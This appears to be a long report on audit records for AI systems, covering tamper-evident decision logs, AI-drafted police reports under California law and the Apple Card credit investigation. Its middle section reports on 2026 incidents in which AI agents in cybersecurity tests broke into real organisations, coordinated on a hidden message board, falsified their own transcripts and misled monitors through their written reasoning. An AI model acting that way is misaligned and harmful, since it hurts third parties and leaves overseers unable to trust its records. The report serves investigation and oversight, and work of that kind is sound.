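| Writes and signs a record but does not wait for the disk | 0.14 ms | 27,193 |
| Waits for the disk to confirm the record | 16.0 ms | about 242 |

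Waiting for the disk cut the number of requests the system handled per second by a factor of more than 110. Adding threads did not help, because entries must go into the sequence one at a time. With eight threads, the system still handled about 243 requests a second, and each request waited twice as long as with four.

This hardly matters for a lender, because at 242 records a second one machine could log about 20 million loan decisions a day. The 16-millisecond delay is also trivial beside the time a large language model takes to write an answer. A busy chatbot service or a large group of AI agents might reach the 242-a-second limit. The figures come from one computer and one simple text-matching policy, so they are only a rough guide to the size of the trade-off. Beshane also acknowledges that an operator with the signing key could still suppress recent records or restore an older copy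 of the whole log.

In a November follow-up, *No Decision Without a Record*, Shaw (2026) tested whether waiting for the disk keeps the record complete. The study used a service that rules on whether AI agents may take particular actions. The service commits each ruling to a hash chain before answering, and returns an error if it can't. Shaw crashed, froze, slowed or cut off parts of the system in 13 ways and compared the chain with a separate list of what the clients had received. Across 70 runs, clients received 125,112 rulings, all of which were in the chain, and another 29,166 requests got an error. Shaw then repeated the database crash with the setting that doesn't wait for the disk. Over five runs, seven rulings that clients had already received were missing from the chains, but every chain still passed its check.

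Conversely, the chain contained 287 rulings that never reached a client and another 4,548 that arrived after the two seconds the client software normally waits. A client that has stopped waiting may already have refused the action, so an auditor can't take a recorded permission as evidence that the agent acted. In the loan case, the trail would need one entry for the decision to refuse Reyes and another for sending the letter.

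The lender also has to decide what happens when the log is unavailable. Shaw's service lets customers choose whether an agent stops until its actions can be recorded, or continues and leaves a marker on the local disk showing that it acted without a ruling. Delaying a loan refusal by an hour does little harm, so stopping seems the better choice for the lender. A hospital might reasonably choose the marker for an urgent alert. Agents continue by default, so customers who want them to stop have to change the setting.

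### What the Brown prototype demonstrates

Ojewale and colleagues built part of their design as a small open-source library. This is the same library whose request hashes would leave Reyes without an explanation. An engineer adds one component to a training script and another to the server. Managers enter the owner, reasons and scope of an approval in a separate tool, which writes them to the same file as these components. A checking program then replays the chain and reports the first mismatch.

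The library is good evidence that one log can hold both technical events and human decisions without much new code. Ojewale and colleagues describe the overhead as low but give no measurements of speed or storage. They report no trial in a working company or with real auditors, and they leave for future work the study of how developers, auditors and regulators use such trails. A long-running service could produce millions of entries, and the prototype has only simple filters for finding the relevant ones.

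The prototype's entries have hashes but no signatures, and the software doesn't send the latest hash to an outsider. Its checker would therefore accept the loan chain even if somebody had cut the refusal off the end or recomputed the hashes of all three events. Without signatures, a reviewer also can't tell whether the named manager entered an approval or a colleague typed it for her.

A timeline doesn't establish causes, so even a complete one would give the mortgage investigators only a possible cause, such as a prompt change a week before the bad advice. They could use the trail to test it if the bank kept the customer's questions. They would put those questions to the same model several times with each prompt, old and new, and compare how often it recommends the unsuitable mortgage.

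## Inference and security logs: the 2026 break-ins during AI cybersecurity tests

In the summer of 2026 Anthropic investigated why its Claude models had broken into the computers of real organisations. It used reruns like the bank's, replaying stored sessions of the models and changing one detail at a time.

The models were taking cybersecurity tests called capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model receives a fictional scenario and has to break into a practice machine to retrieve a piece of secret text, the flag. The model works as an agent, issuing commands for hours. These run in a *sandbox*, a computing environment that is supposed to keep the model away from other systems.

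Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) appeared on 30 July, and a fuller assessment in September added a fourth incident. *Incident Report* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes similar behaviour in the institute's own tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

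The investigators used two kinds of log. An *inference log* records a model's inputs and outputs. For an agent, this is the transcript, the full text of the session with every tool call and result. *Security logs* are computers' records of logins, permissions and network traffic, whether a person or a program caused them.

### How long the break-ins went unnoticed

| Investigation | First sign | When the agents acted | Delay |
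|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Alert about outgoing network traffic, 28 July | 25 to 28 July | Up to three days |
| OpenAI | Alert about unusual use of credentials, 19 July | Inside Hugging Face from 11 July | About eight days |
| Anthropic, first three incidents | Search of old transcripts, from 23 July | April onwards | Up to about three months |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | Collection of transcripts for outside investigators, August | January | About seven months |

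AISI found out fastest because its security team was watching the network. An alert showed data leaving a test machine through a service that disguises where traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had proposed malicious code to a real open-source project. They stopped every run within an hour of the alert. They then reviewed all 122 runs with automated scans and expert reading, and found 19 unsanctioned actions across ten runs. Nine of those ten were among the 43 runs that used Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. AISI acknowledges that a monitor built for the test could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner.

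OpenAI had earlier signs but did not connect them. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using an internal software server as a message board, and saw agents reaching the internet when they should not have. When the same server had an outage in early July, the leaders who dealt with it did not know about the message board or why it mattered. Their staff rebuilt the server, which happened to clear the agents' messages and so destroyed evidence, unless somebody had kept a copy. Testing resumed, and by 8 July the agents had a new message board.

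Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, contacted the company the next day to find out whether the intrusion had affected its data. Three days later, OpenAI's staff traced the attack to their own agents.

Anthropic had held the evidence in its transcripts for months, but nobody searched them for this behaviour until OpenAI's disclosure prompted a review on 23 July. Staff found the first three incidents the next day. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but had generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts afterwards. Anthropic could at first reach only two of the three affected organisations, and neither had detected the activity.

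Anthropic's first search used AI agents and covered 141,006 runs in which the company believed a model could have reached the internet. It missed a set of transcripts that should have been included, one of which contained the January incident. Staff came across the set in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models and had agreed to investigate.

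Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Finding the known cases again is only a modest check on the search, because Anthropic already knew what they looked like when it designed the search. A separately compiled, complete list of test runs would be a better safeguard, because a reviewer could use it to see what the search had left out.

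### What each record could settle

| Record | What a reviewer can learn from it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | The model's instructions, what it wrote and the order of events | Whether the stated reasons were the real ones |
| Tool-call log kept out of the agent's reach | Which commands actually ran, and their results | Why the agent issued them |
| Identity and access log | Which credentials opened which system, and when | Whether the owner or somebody else used them |
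| Network log | Which outside machines exchanged data with the test | The purpose of the exchange, and often its content |
| Test configuration | What access the agent had and whether the task was solvable | What the agent did with that access |

In the transcripts of Anthropic's incidents, every prompt stated wrongly that the model had no internet access. A set-up error had left the connection open, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the outside company that had built the tests, knew about it until the July review. Anthropic concedes that both companies could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. In a test meant to have no internet access, a single connection to a public address is enough to justify an alert, whatever the model has written about its surroundings. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, so ordinary traffic was little sign of a problem, and its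 alert depended on the unusual route the data took.

The configuration is also needed to understand the January incident. An early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable, then issued the command to abandon the task, which failed because of a second configuration error. The model tried to give up seven more times during the session, but it also broke into a third party's machine and read one person's private information. A tool-call log would show the failed commands, but only someone who also knew the configuration could tell that a working command would have ended the session before the break-in.

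Impossible tasks were a factor in the other investigations too. OpenAI checked its past results and found that 198 of the 898 tasks in the test had never been solved by any of its models. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. At AISI, a faulty prompt led agents in some runs to believe that they could not solve the challenge within its limits. The prompt does not fully explain their conduct, because agents with adequate instructions behaved the same way in other runs.

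OpenAI got the alert that led to the discovery from identity logs, but in a login record, the use of a stolen credential looks much like use by its owner. The agents had entered Hugging Face with credentials that its users had accidentally exposed online, so investigators needed the agents' transcripts and messages to establish who had used the credentials and what for.

OpenAI gave outside investigators an unusual amount of this material. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe spending six days at the company's offices working with about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. They estimate that roughly 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack.

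The investigators also found that the agents had looked for ways to fake, edit or delete their own transcripts because the agents wrongly expected an automated scorer to read them. In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, agents had made the record show a different command from the one that ran. All the falsification the investigators saw was small in scale. As with the falsified Aider records, a hash chain would not have exposed it, but a separate log of executed commands could have, if the agent could not alter that log.

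The transcripts were so long that Wijk and colleagues had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. Their first data set was incomplete, and OpenAI invited them back twice to clarify and extend it. Even the final set lacked a small fraction of the agents' communication. They also had to reconstruct message times and could not find out why so many agents stopped early on 12 July.

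Investigators can also misread a complete transcript. Anthropic first stated in its September assessment that one model's malicious package had stayed online for about 90 minutes and that another model had penetrated several neighbouring systems. On 10 September, it corrected these to less than an hour and one system.

### The fields an agent's log should hold

In the Singapore Consensus, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) set out ten principles for managing agents. Under the auditability principle, logs should record the agent's inputs, each tool call with its parameters and output, the outcome, and the agent's reasoning. That reasoning should include how the agent divided up its goal, which plans it rejected and how retrieved information influenced it. Under a separate principle, agents should have a verifiable identity so that reviewers can establish which agent acted, on whose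 behalf and with what authorisation.

Agents' identities are hard to record because agents can start other agents that exist only briefly. At OpenAI, the agents chose their own names on the message board. Wijk and colleagues at first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of a project. On their third visit, they learned that it was the name of an agent that had assigned work to hundreds of others.

Many companies use OpenTelemetry, an open project that standardises the names of log fields so that different monitoring tools can read the same records. Its basic unit is the *span*, which covers one operation. *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines the span for a call to a model, and *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* extends the scheme to agents. Honeycomb, a monitoring company, requires its customers to fill in the conversation identifier, the agent's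 name and the type of operation, such as a chat, a retrieval or a tool call. OpenObserve, another monitoring company, lists separate fields for the model that the customer requested and the model that responded. In the loan case, comparing these two fields could show that the provider had substituted one model for another, if the provider reported the change.

The standard settings leave out most of what investigators needed in 2026. OpenObserve notes that the text of prompts and responses is not recorded by default, because it routinely contains personal information. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* also makes it optional to record the definitions of the tools available to the agent. An operator who accepted these defaults could count an agent's tool calls and tokens but would not have the text that Anthropic searched.

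The conventions for agents are also still in development. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes to the generative AI fields in every release from 1.37 to 1.41, including new fields for tool calls, retrieval and reasoning tokens. A field missing from an old log may not have existed when the log was written, so each log should record which version it follows.

The following list combines the two sets of recommendations with what the investigators lacked in 2026:

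| Group | What to record | Why a reviewer needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Agent and session identifiers, the agent that started this one, and the person or organisation it acts for | To attribute each action |
| Authority | Systems and actions in scope, who authorised them and until when | To judge whether an action was permitted |
| Model | Provider, model requested, model that responded, exact version | To replay the session on the same model |
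| Inputs | Instructions, retrieved material, tool definitions | To see what the model had to work with |
| Actions | Time, tool, parameters, full result or error | To reconstruct the sequence |
| Reasoning | The model's written reasoning, stored so that software can separate it from the actions | To assess the actions with and without the explanation |
| Environment | Network rules, software versions and the result of a check before the run | To find access that the prompt denied |
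| Outcome | Effects on outside systems, alerts, human approvals and interruptions | To establish the harm and who responded |

Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify the configuration before every test and to monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network activity during the test. It also wants prompts to state limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" still applies if someone has left a connection open, but a model told "You do not have internet access" may assume that any connection it finds is part of the exercise.

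Some of these entries must come from software the agent cannot control. Bengio and colleagues recommend that monitoring run independently of an agent's reports about itself. They also note that logs become targets because they may contain sensitive inputs and tool parameters. Anthropic published a lightly redacted transcript of the Mythos 5 incident but withheld the others to protect the organisations its models had attacked.

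### Written reasoning as evidence

In July Anthropic said that Mythos 5 had believed it was in a simulation when it published a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems installed the package. Anthropic based its explanation on the model's written reasoning, in which the model repeatedly called its surroundings simulated. In September Anthropic withdrew the explanation, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based solely on what the model had written.

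In 2025 Anthropic tested how often models mention the hints they used to reach an answer. Bengio and colleagues cite the company's research as a sign that a model's written reasoning does not always match what drives its output. The newer experiments go further by testing the explanation a model gave for a particular act.

Anthropic's researchers first showed each tool result from the Mythos 5 session, on its own, to a separate copy of the model. The copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system. In the original session, the model's reasoning had clearly treated only about 1% of them that way. The model could evidently recognise the signs, but the preceding session had biased how it interpreted them.

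The researchers then edited the transcript at the point where the model was about to commit to publishing the package, and let it continue from there many times. With stronger evidence that the target was real, the model wrote that the target might be real in 88% of continuations, up from about 11%, but it still acted outside the sandbox in about 45%. If the model had been acting this way because it believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have made it act outside the sandbox less often.

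The belief still had some effect. When the researchers inserted a line stating that the machine was live on the public internet, the model never went ahead with the package by the original route, but in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated way to publish instead. The model also seems to have been more likely to continue with a course of action once it was under way. A reminder of the task's limits stopped it 90% of the time if the reminder came immediately before the next action, but only 40% of the time if it came three turns earlier.

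The model answered the researchers' questions inconsistently. It admitted possible harm in 13% of replies ordinarily, and in 27% when the researchers described the question as a private note that the operators would not read. The researchers also used experimental tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. For 44 of the 234 actions where the model's reasoning described the environment as simulated, the tools translated its internal activity as a sign that the environment was real. These tools can invent content, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest.

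Written reasoning explained the behavior more reliably in the case of Claude Opus 4.7, which attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. The model wrote that the company was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise. More evidence that the company was real hardly changed how often the model engaged with it (69% of continuations before, 67% after). A notice on the company's system forbidding access cut this to 23%, and most of the remaining engagement was harmless reading. A direct prohibition from the operator cut it to zero. These results fit the model's written reasoning, in which its mistake was about whether it had permission.

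An accurate transcript of one session can still mislead an auditor about what the model usually does. In July Anthropic was somewhat encouraged that an unreleased research model had recognised a real company and stopped attacking it. When the researchers replayed the session from that moment, the model backed off within ten turns in only 5.5% of attempts.

Replays also have limits. They begin partway through a session, so the model may just be continuing earlier harmful behaviour. In the longer replays, another model invented the results of tool calls, and AI graders classified most of the outputs. Anthropic trusts comparisons between conditions more than any single percentage. All of these tests required the full tool results and access to the same version of the model, which is a strong reason to keep both.

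The reasoning in OpenAI's transcripts was often incriminating. One agent wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" but carried on. An admission like this is better evidence than an excuse, because a bias towards finishing the task would tend to produce excuses rather than reasons to stop.

A model's written excuses can also mislead the software that companies use to check transcripts. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of the model's actions in the Mythos 5 session, but about 50% with the written reasoning removed. In the research model's case, however, the monitor caught the incident only because the model's reasoning described the harm. It flagged nothing in the tool calls and results. To catch both kinds of case, a company would have to run the check twice, with and without the reasoning.

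How far an investigator can trust a model's written reasoning depends partly on how the developer trained the model. By April 2026, Anthropic had found that it had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning in a fraction of its runs. Anthropic tries to avoid this because such training might teach a model to hide its real reasons. An investigator reading an agent's transcript therefore needs to know whether that model went through such a run, and only the training log can show this.

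## Who wrote what: AI-drafted police reports in California

Unlike an agent's transcript, a police report written by an officer and a model usually doesn't show which words came from the model, because the officer edits the model's draft and then signs the whole report. The loan case would raise the same problem if the loan officer had reworded the model's one-sentence reason before sending Reyes her letter.

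The most popular tool for drafting police reports in the United States is Draft One, made by Axon, the country's largest supplier of body cameras. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes the process. When an officer stops recording, her camera's audio uploads automatically and software transcribes it. She chooses the recordings, enters the type of incident, the level of any charge and whether she made an arrest, and can type or dictate further details. A language model uses these to write a narrative, usually in the first person, with bracketed placeholders for details missing from the audio. It uses the recordings' audio but not their video. The officer edits the draft, types her name under a statement that she has reviewed it and that it matches her recollection, and submits the report or copies the text into her department's records system.

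Ferguson's *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports* (2025) notes that a police report is often the only official account of an incident. It influences whether a court finds probable cause, whether the suspect stays in jail before trial and what plea bargain the prosecutor offers, so a small error can do a lot of damage. Criminal Legal News' *Generative Suspicion* describes a 2024 memo from prosecutors in King County, which includes Seattle, about a Draft One report that placed an officer at a crime scene he had not attended. The office stopped accepting narratives written with AI. A better-known error comes from Heber City, Utah, where a Disney film playing in the background led a draft to say that an officer had turned into a frog. SmarterArticles' *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (2026) calls this the safest kind of error because nobody would approve it. The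 false statement about the absent officer would have been harder to notice because it was plausible.

### The draft that disappeared

In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, published an investigation of Draft One based on police reports, emails, contracts, software settings and Axon's manuals. EFF found that the software did not keep the model's draft after the officer copied the text and closed the window, so the officer could only rely on her memory to tell her sentences from the model's.

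The logs showed that an officer had requested a draft and signed the acknowledgement, and whether anyone had changed the settings. An auditor could use them to establish that an officer had used AI on a given report, but could not see the text the AI had written.

Some departments could not list their AI-assisted reports. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that such reports were not searchable. According to Kiowa County Press, they had deliberately turned off Draft One's default disclosure. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 reports from about four months, because it required a line about Draft One at the bottom of each report and could search for those words.

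Axon had better records of Draft One use than its customers did. When a journalist asked the police in Frederick, Colorado, for their Draft One reports, an Axon representative first said that staff would have to go through each user's audit trail. Axon then exported the list for the department, because it tracked internally which reports had used the product.

Axon openly explained why it didn't keep drafts. A senior product manager told a roundtable that "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors, who must disclose relevant evidence to the defence in criminal cases. A stored draft might be part of that evidence. Another Axon director added that an officer using a word processor wouldn't have to save every version of a report. EFF replied that a word-processed report has one author, whereas a Draft One report combines text from Axon's system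 with an officer's edits, and so should count as two records.

EFF has the better argument. An officer who deletes a sentence from a word processor discards her own wording of what she remembers, whereas Draft One's text comes from a program that did not witness the incident. Comparing that text with the signed report may reveal a machine error or a change in the officer's account. Axon is right that stored drafts give lawyers more to argue about, including harmless mistakes that the officer fixed, but courts should respond by weighing the differences sensibly. The text costs almost nothing to store alongside hours of video.

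### What California requires

California's governor signed Senate Bill 524 (SB 524) in October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 as section 13663 of the California Penal Code. The law requires every law enforcement agency to have a policy on AI-assisted reports. The San Diego Police Department (2025) told its staff that the requirement applies whether or not an agency uses AI.

Under the policy, an official report written partly or wholly with AI must name each program used. It must also state, on each page or within the body of the text, "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence." The officer who prepared the report must sign it to verify that they reviewed its contents and that the facts are true and correct.

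The agency must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the official report. The law defines a first draft as the initial narrative "produced solely by artificial intelligence". A draft does not count as the officer's statement, which presumably prevents a lawyer from confronting the officer with text the AI wrote as if it were her own earlier statement.

For the same period, the agency must maintain an audit trail that identifies at least the person who used AI and any video or audio footage used to create the report. This requirement adds little by itself. A spokesperson for the Fresno police said in KVPR's *New state law requires additional safeguards when police use generative AI* (2025) that Draft One already produced the required trail. His department still needed a way to store the first draft and had to extend the disclosure from the first page to every printed page.

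As introduced in February, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 524* (2025) would have required agencies to keep every draft before the final report. By July the requirement covered only the first draft, but amendments reproduced in *SB 524* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, would still have required the audit trail to identify anyone who changed the report. The enacted law does not require this. It also makes the agency responsible for the trail, whereas the July text made the drafting program responsible.

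The Peace Officers Research Association of California (PORAC), a police lobbying group, had pressed for a narrower bill. It objected to the cost of keeping drafts and feared that defence lawyers would use the disclosure to discredit officers who had only corrected their grammar. The enacted definition largely addresses the concern about grammar correction. It covers systems that draft narratives from camera recordings, or that use generative AI to turn an officer's dictation into a narrative. This excludes ordinary spell-checkers, but it might also exclude a general chatbot into which an officer typed a summary.

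Anyone relying on a summary of the law should check which version it describes. *SB 524 Creates Recordkeeping Requirements for AI-Assisted Police Reports*, by the California law firm LCW, states that agencies must keep all drafts and record who made edits, as earlier versions of the bill required. A defence lawyer who relied on it might demand an editing history that the final law doesn't require the agency to create.

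### What Draft One records in 2026

The bill's sponsor, the California Public Defenders Association, had told the committee that Draft One could already meet all the bill's requirements with a change to its settings. But no setting made Draft One keep the first draft of a report, which the bill required. When the governor signed the bill, EFF pointed out that either Axon would have to change the product or officers would have to save the drafts themselves. Axon scheduled a feature that keeps the original draft for release in December 2025, and the May 2026 guide describes how it works.

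The feature is off by default. Axon says this is because departments should update their policies and retention schedules before the software starts storing drafts. That is reasonable in a state without such a law, but a California department that installs the update without turning the feature on will not comply.

The guide lists these entries in Draft One's audit trails:

| Event | What the entry records |
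|---|---|
| Officer requests a draft | Name, IP address (the network address of the computer), recordings used, incident type, charge level, whether there was an arrest, and whether the officer added narration |
| Software produces the draft | That it succeeded |
| Officer signs the acknowledgement | The full text of the statement she signed |
| Administrator changes the settings | Which settings changed |
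| Someone downloads the original draft, or the system deletes it | That the download or deletion took place |

Departments can block Draft One for certain incidents, and by default it is unavailable for felonies and for any incident involving an arrest. If an officer enters a felony, the software blocks the request, and she then gets a draft by changing the entry to a misdemeanour, the log contains both requests. The record of settings changes would also show when a department began to keep drafts. This would help an auditor, who could then look for AI-assisted reports that officers had signed after 1 January without a stored draft.

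A department can now also run a usage report on Draft One across all its officers, which addresses part of EFF's complaint. Matching each draft to a signed police report may still take work. Axon's own records system links the log to the police report, but if a department uses another company's system, the log entries are linked to the officer and the recordings, and staff have to find the police report elsewhere.

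The system does not store later edits or the text that the officer dictates or types to help the model, although the log records that she supplied some text. The guide does not list the model version among the logged fields. *From Weapons to Events* (2026), a study of AI in policing, argues that a person contesting an AI-generated claim needs the model version, a log of the model's output, the stretch of footage cited for the claim, and the system's error rates in similar conditions. California's minimum covers the footage as a whole and the first output, but not the model version, the exact stretch of footage or the error rates.

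An officer who works in Axon's evidence system can copy short passages, up to half of the draft in total, before the software prompts her to sign. If she stops there, the log would contain a request with no acknowledgement, even though half of the model's text might be in the report. She would still have to sign the official report, which California requires separately.

Deletion is another risk. Departments can set the software to delete a draft when they delete the recordings behind it. Section 13663 requires them to keep the draft as long as the report, so automatic deletion would break the law if a department keeps reports longer than recordings. Axon advises such departments to leave the option off and keep all drafts indefinitely. In Axon's records system, redacting a narrative for a partial court seal also deletes the whole original draft, unless someone has already downloaded a copy.

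### Comparing a first draft with a signed report

In an invented example, Officer Lee answers a shoplifting call at a pharmacy, where a clerk accuses a man called Cole. The department has kept the first draft, and a reviewer sets it beside the report that Lee signed:

| First draft | Signed report | What the comparison shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clerk said Cole took two bottles. | The clerk said Cole took two bottles. | The model's wording survived | Whether Lee checked it |
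| Officer Diaz searched Cole's bag. | I searched Cole's bag. | Somebody changed who made the search | Who changed it, and which version is right |
| Cole admitted taking the bottles. | Cole admitted taking the bottles. | The claim was there before any editing | Whether it came from the recording or from Lee |
| [INSERT Cole's condition] | Cole smelled of alcohol. | A person filled the gap | Whether it is true |

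The change from Diaz to Lee looks like a correction. Perhaps the software picked up Diaz's voice on the radio and placed him at the scene, much as in the King County report. But if Diaz did make the search, the draft was right and the signed report is false. The reviewer has to watch the video to find out. The claim about alcohol is harder to check because a camera can't record a smell.

The alleged confession matters most to Cole. Suppose he says "yeah" several times on the recording while the clerk is talking. EFF warned that the software might treat such a word as an admission when the speaker only meant that he was listening. If the log shows Lee added no narration, the reviewer has good reason to think the model made this mistake. If Lee did add some, she may have typed "he confessed", and the model may have put her words into its draft. Axon does not store what she typed, so nobody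 could tell whether the confession came from her or the model. The law treats the first draft as the work of AI alone, but that draft can contain the officer's account in the model's phrasing.

The stored draft would still help if Lee contradicted her report in court. EFF worried that an officer in that position could blame the AI and nobody could prove otherwise. If the disputed sentence is missing from the first draft, that excuse is much weaker. The AI could still have written the sentence in a later version, since Draft One lets officers ask for a shorter or longer version or add details after seeing the draft, and California requires the agency to keep only the first one. If the sentence is in the first draft, Lee can show that it came from the AI's draft, but she still signed a statement that the facts were true.

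Some departments try to force a proper review by requiring officers to change a minimum share of the words, ranging from 10% to 40%. The draft above has 17 words, excluding the placeholder. Lee replaced two and added four, so on a simple count she changed about a third. That would meet a 20% requirement, although she left the doubtful confession alone. Axon also counts words that the officer only moves, so she could raise her total by rearranging paragraphs. The rule also forces an officer who agrees with every word to make unnecessary edits, which a reviewer may mistake for corrections.

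Another setting inserts absurd sentences into the draft, such as one about a spy network of trained squirrels, and blocks the report until the officer deletes them. Deleting them is some evidence that she looked through the text, but poor evidence that she compared it with the recording, because she can spot them without knowing anything about the case. The software inserts these sentences after it saves the original draft, so comparing that draft with the final report won't show that she deleted them.

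The time between draft and signature might be more informative. If the log shows that Lee signed 40 seconds after the software produced a 600-word narrative, she can hardly have read it. An hour's gap would prove little, since she could have spent it on another call. No record of her edits could show whether the draft had altered her memory. The ACLU, a civil liberties organisation, considers that problem impossible to solve even in theory.

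### Whether supervisors catch the errors

A supervisor normally approves a report after the officer signs it, and departments could log that approval too. An experiment published in 2026 suggests that this record would be weak evidence of accuracy. Adams et al. gave 92 police supervisors, who had approved reports for 22 years on average, a set of 80 reports from an earlier randomised trial. Officers had written 20 of them with Draft One, but the supervisors did not know which. Their guesses about AI use were no better than chance.

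Supervisors rated the AI-assisted reports as less accurate. Adams estimates that the effect would move a typical report from the 50th percentile to about the 36th. If AI made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance about 4% of the time. This is only moderate evidence, because the researchers tested several qualities and found no reliable difference in overall quality. The ratings also measure how accurate the reports seemed to supervisors, not whether they matched the footage.

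The approval rates are more worrying. Supervisors approved about 22% of reports whether or not the officer had used AI, even though they rated the AI-assisted reports as less complete, as one would expect when software works only from a transcript. An approval entry would be more useful if it recorded whether the supervisor had watched the footage and what she had asked the officer to change.

### Courts and other states

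There is little public evidence of how well California agencies have complied with the law in its first year. *Law Enforcement use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a staff newsletter from the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department, describes the required disclosure and signature and the duty to keep the first draft. It shows that the department told its staff about the law, but checking whether they follow it would require a sample of reports and stored drafts. No published ruling appears to have depended on a first draft kept under section 13663.

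The law requires the agency to keep the draft but does not itself give defendants a right to see it. The ordinary disclosure rules determine whether the defence receives a copy. *From Weapons to Events* describes a resulting imbalance in which the police hold the footage, outputs and logs, while defendants, witnesses and people who complain about the police see them only through disclosure.

The clearest judicial criticism so far came from Chicago in November 2025 and concerned federal immigration agents, whom California's law does not cover. Judge Sara Ellis wrote in a footnote to a 223-page opinion that using ChatGPT for use-of-force reports undermined the agents' credibility and might explain the reports' inaccuracy (Fortune, 2025). She knew about the practice because a body camera had recorded an agent giving ChatGPT a brief prompt and asking for a narrative.

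Most of the other state laws require less than California's. CNA (2026), a US research organisation, compared the rules on police AI in California, Texas, Colorado and Utah, and listed draft retention only for California. Utah's *S.B. 180*, passed in 2025, requires a disclaimer on AI-assisted reports and a certificate that the author checked them for accuracy. From these alone, a reviewer could tell that AI contributed to a report, but not which part. According to SmarterArticles, Wyoming did not specifically require disclosure or draft retention in August 2026, when police in three of its cities were testing AI tools for writing reports and examining evidence.

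Utah's legislators considered going further this year. A version of the Utah Legislature's *S.B. 205* would have made police publish their policies on generative AI and explain how they used certain settings in the software. The state Senate passed the bill 28 to 0, but FastDemocracy's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026) records that it came back from the House in March without becoming law. Publishing the settings would be an easy addition to California's rules and would let residents check whether their local police had switched on draft retention.

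## Explaining a refusal: credit decisions and the Apple Card investigation

Dana Reyes wants to know why a lender refused her. Answering her requires a different record from the saved first draft that can help establish who wrote a sentence in a police report. When New York investigated the Apple Card, the bank that issued it could explain its decisions to the regulator but had told its customers very little about them.

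### The complaints and the investigation

Apple and the bank Goldman Sachs launched the Apple Card in August 2019. Advertisements stressed Apple's role, but Goldman set the credit policy and decided each application. On 7 November a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that the bank had offered him a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns and lived in a state where spouses own property in common. He blamed sex discrimination and suspected the bank's algorithm. A customer service agent couldn't explain the difference. Goldman also made new customers wait six months before they could qualify for a higher limit. One of Apple's co-founders replied that he too had received a far better offer than his wife.

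According to the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), investigators reviewed several thousand pages of records and written answers from Apple and Goldman Sachs, and interviewed witnesses and applicants who had complained. They also analysed Goldman's data on nearly 400,000 New Yorkers who applied between the card's launch and the first complaints.

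The investigators looked for two kinds of discrimination. *Disparate treatment* means intentionally using a characteristic such as sex in a lending decision, so they searched for any policy that gave women lower limits or judged them by different standards. *Disparate impact* means that a policy neutral on its face produces unequal results. They tested for it with regression analysis, which estimates how strongly one characteristic is associated with a result when others are held equal. They found no violation of either kind, and women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes.

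The Department also asked Goldman to explain its decision on each person who had complained of discrimination. The bank identified the factors behind every decision, including credit scores, debts, income and missed payments, and they appeared consistent with its credit policy. Spouses who shared a bank account typically had different credit scores. In some couples, only one spouse was named on the mortgage, or one had several credit cards and the other had one.

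This is fairly strong evidence that Goldman did not treat women worse than men with similar finances. But the published report omits the regression coefficients, the margins of error and how the investigators determined which applicants were women, so outsiders can't check the result. The regression also takes applicants' financial characteristics as given. The Department acknowledged that income and credit history often reflect past discrimination, and that a lender can legally pass on its effects.

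The investigation's report criticised customer service and transparency. US law obliged Goldman to explain a refusal but not a low limit, so customers with low limits had no right to the reasons that the bank later gave the regulator. Goldman was under pressure to launch on time and seemed unprepared for results that would surprise people. After the complaints, Goldman dropped the six-month wait. In June 2020 Apple and Goldman began offering some refused applicants a list of steps towards approval. By the time of the report, more than 70,000 people had enrolled and nearly 5,000 had been approved for a card.

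### What the lender has to keep

Suppose that Reyes's lender had used a simple points score instead of a language model. The score adds up points for four factors, and the lender approves anyone with at least 200. On 3 March Reyes gets 180. To answer her complaint in June, the lender needs these records:

| Record | In Reyes's case | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs as they stood that day | Her application and credit file on 3 March | Staff explain the decision from later data |
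| Model version | The points table in force on 3 March | Staff test a different model |
| Score | 180 | Nobody can tell how close she came |
| Threshold | 200 | A later pass mark makes the decision look wrong |
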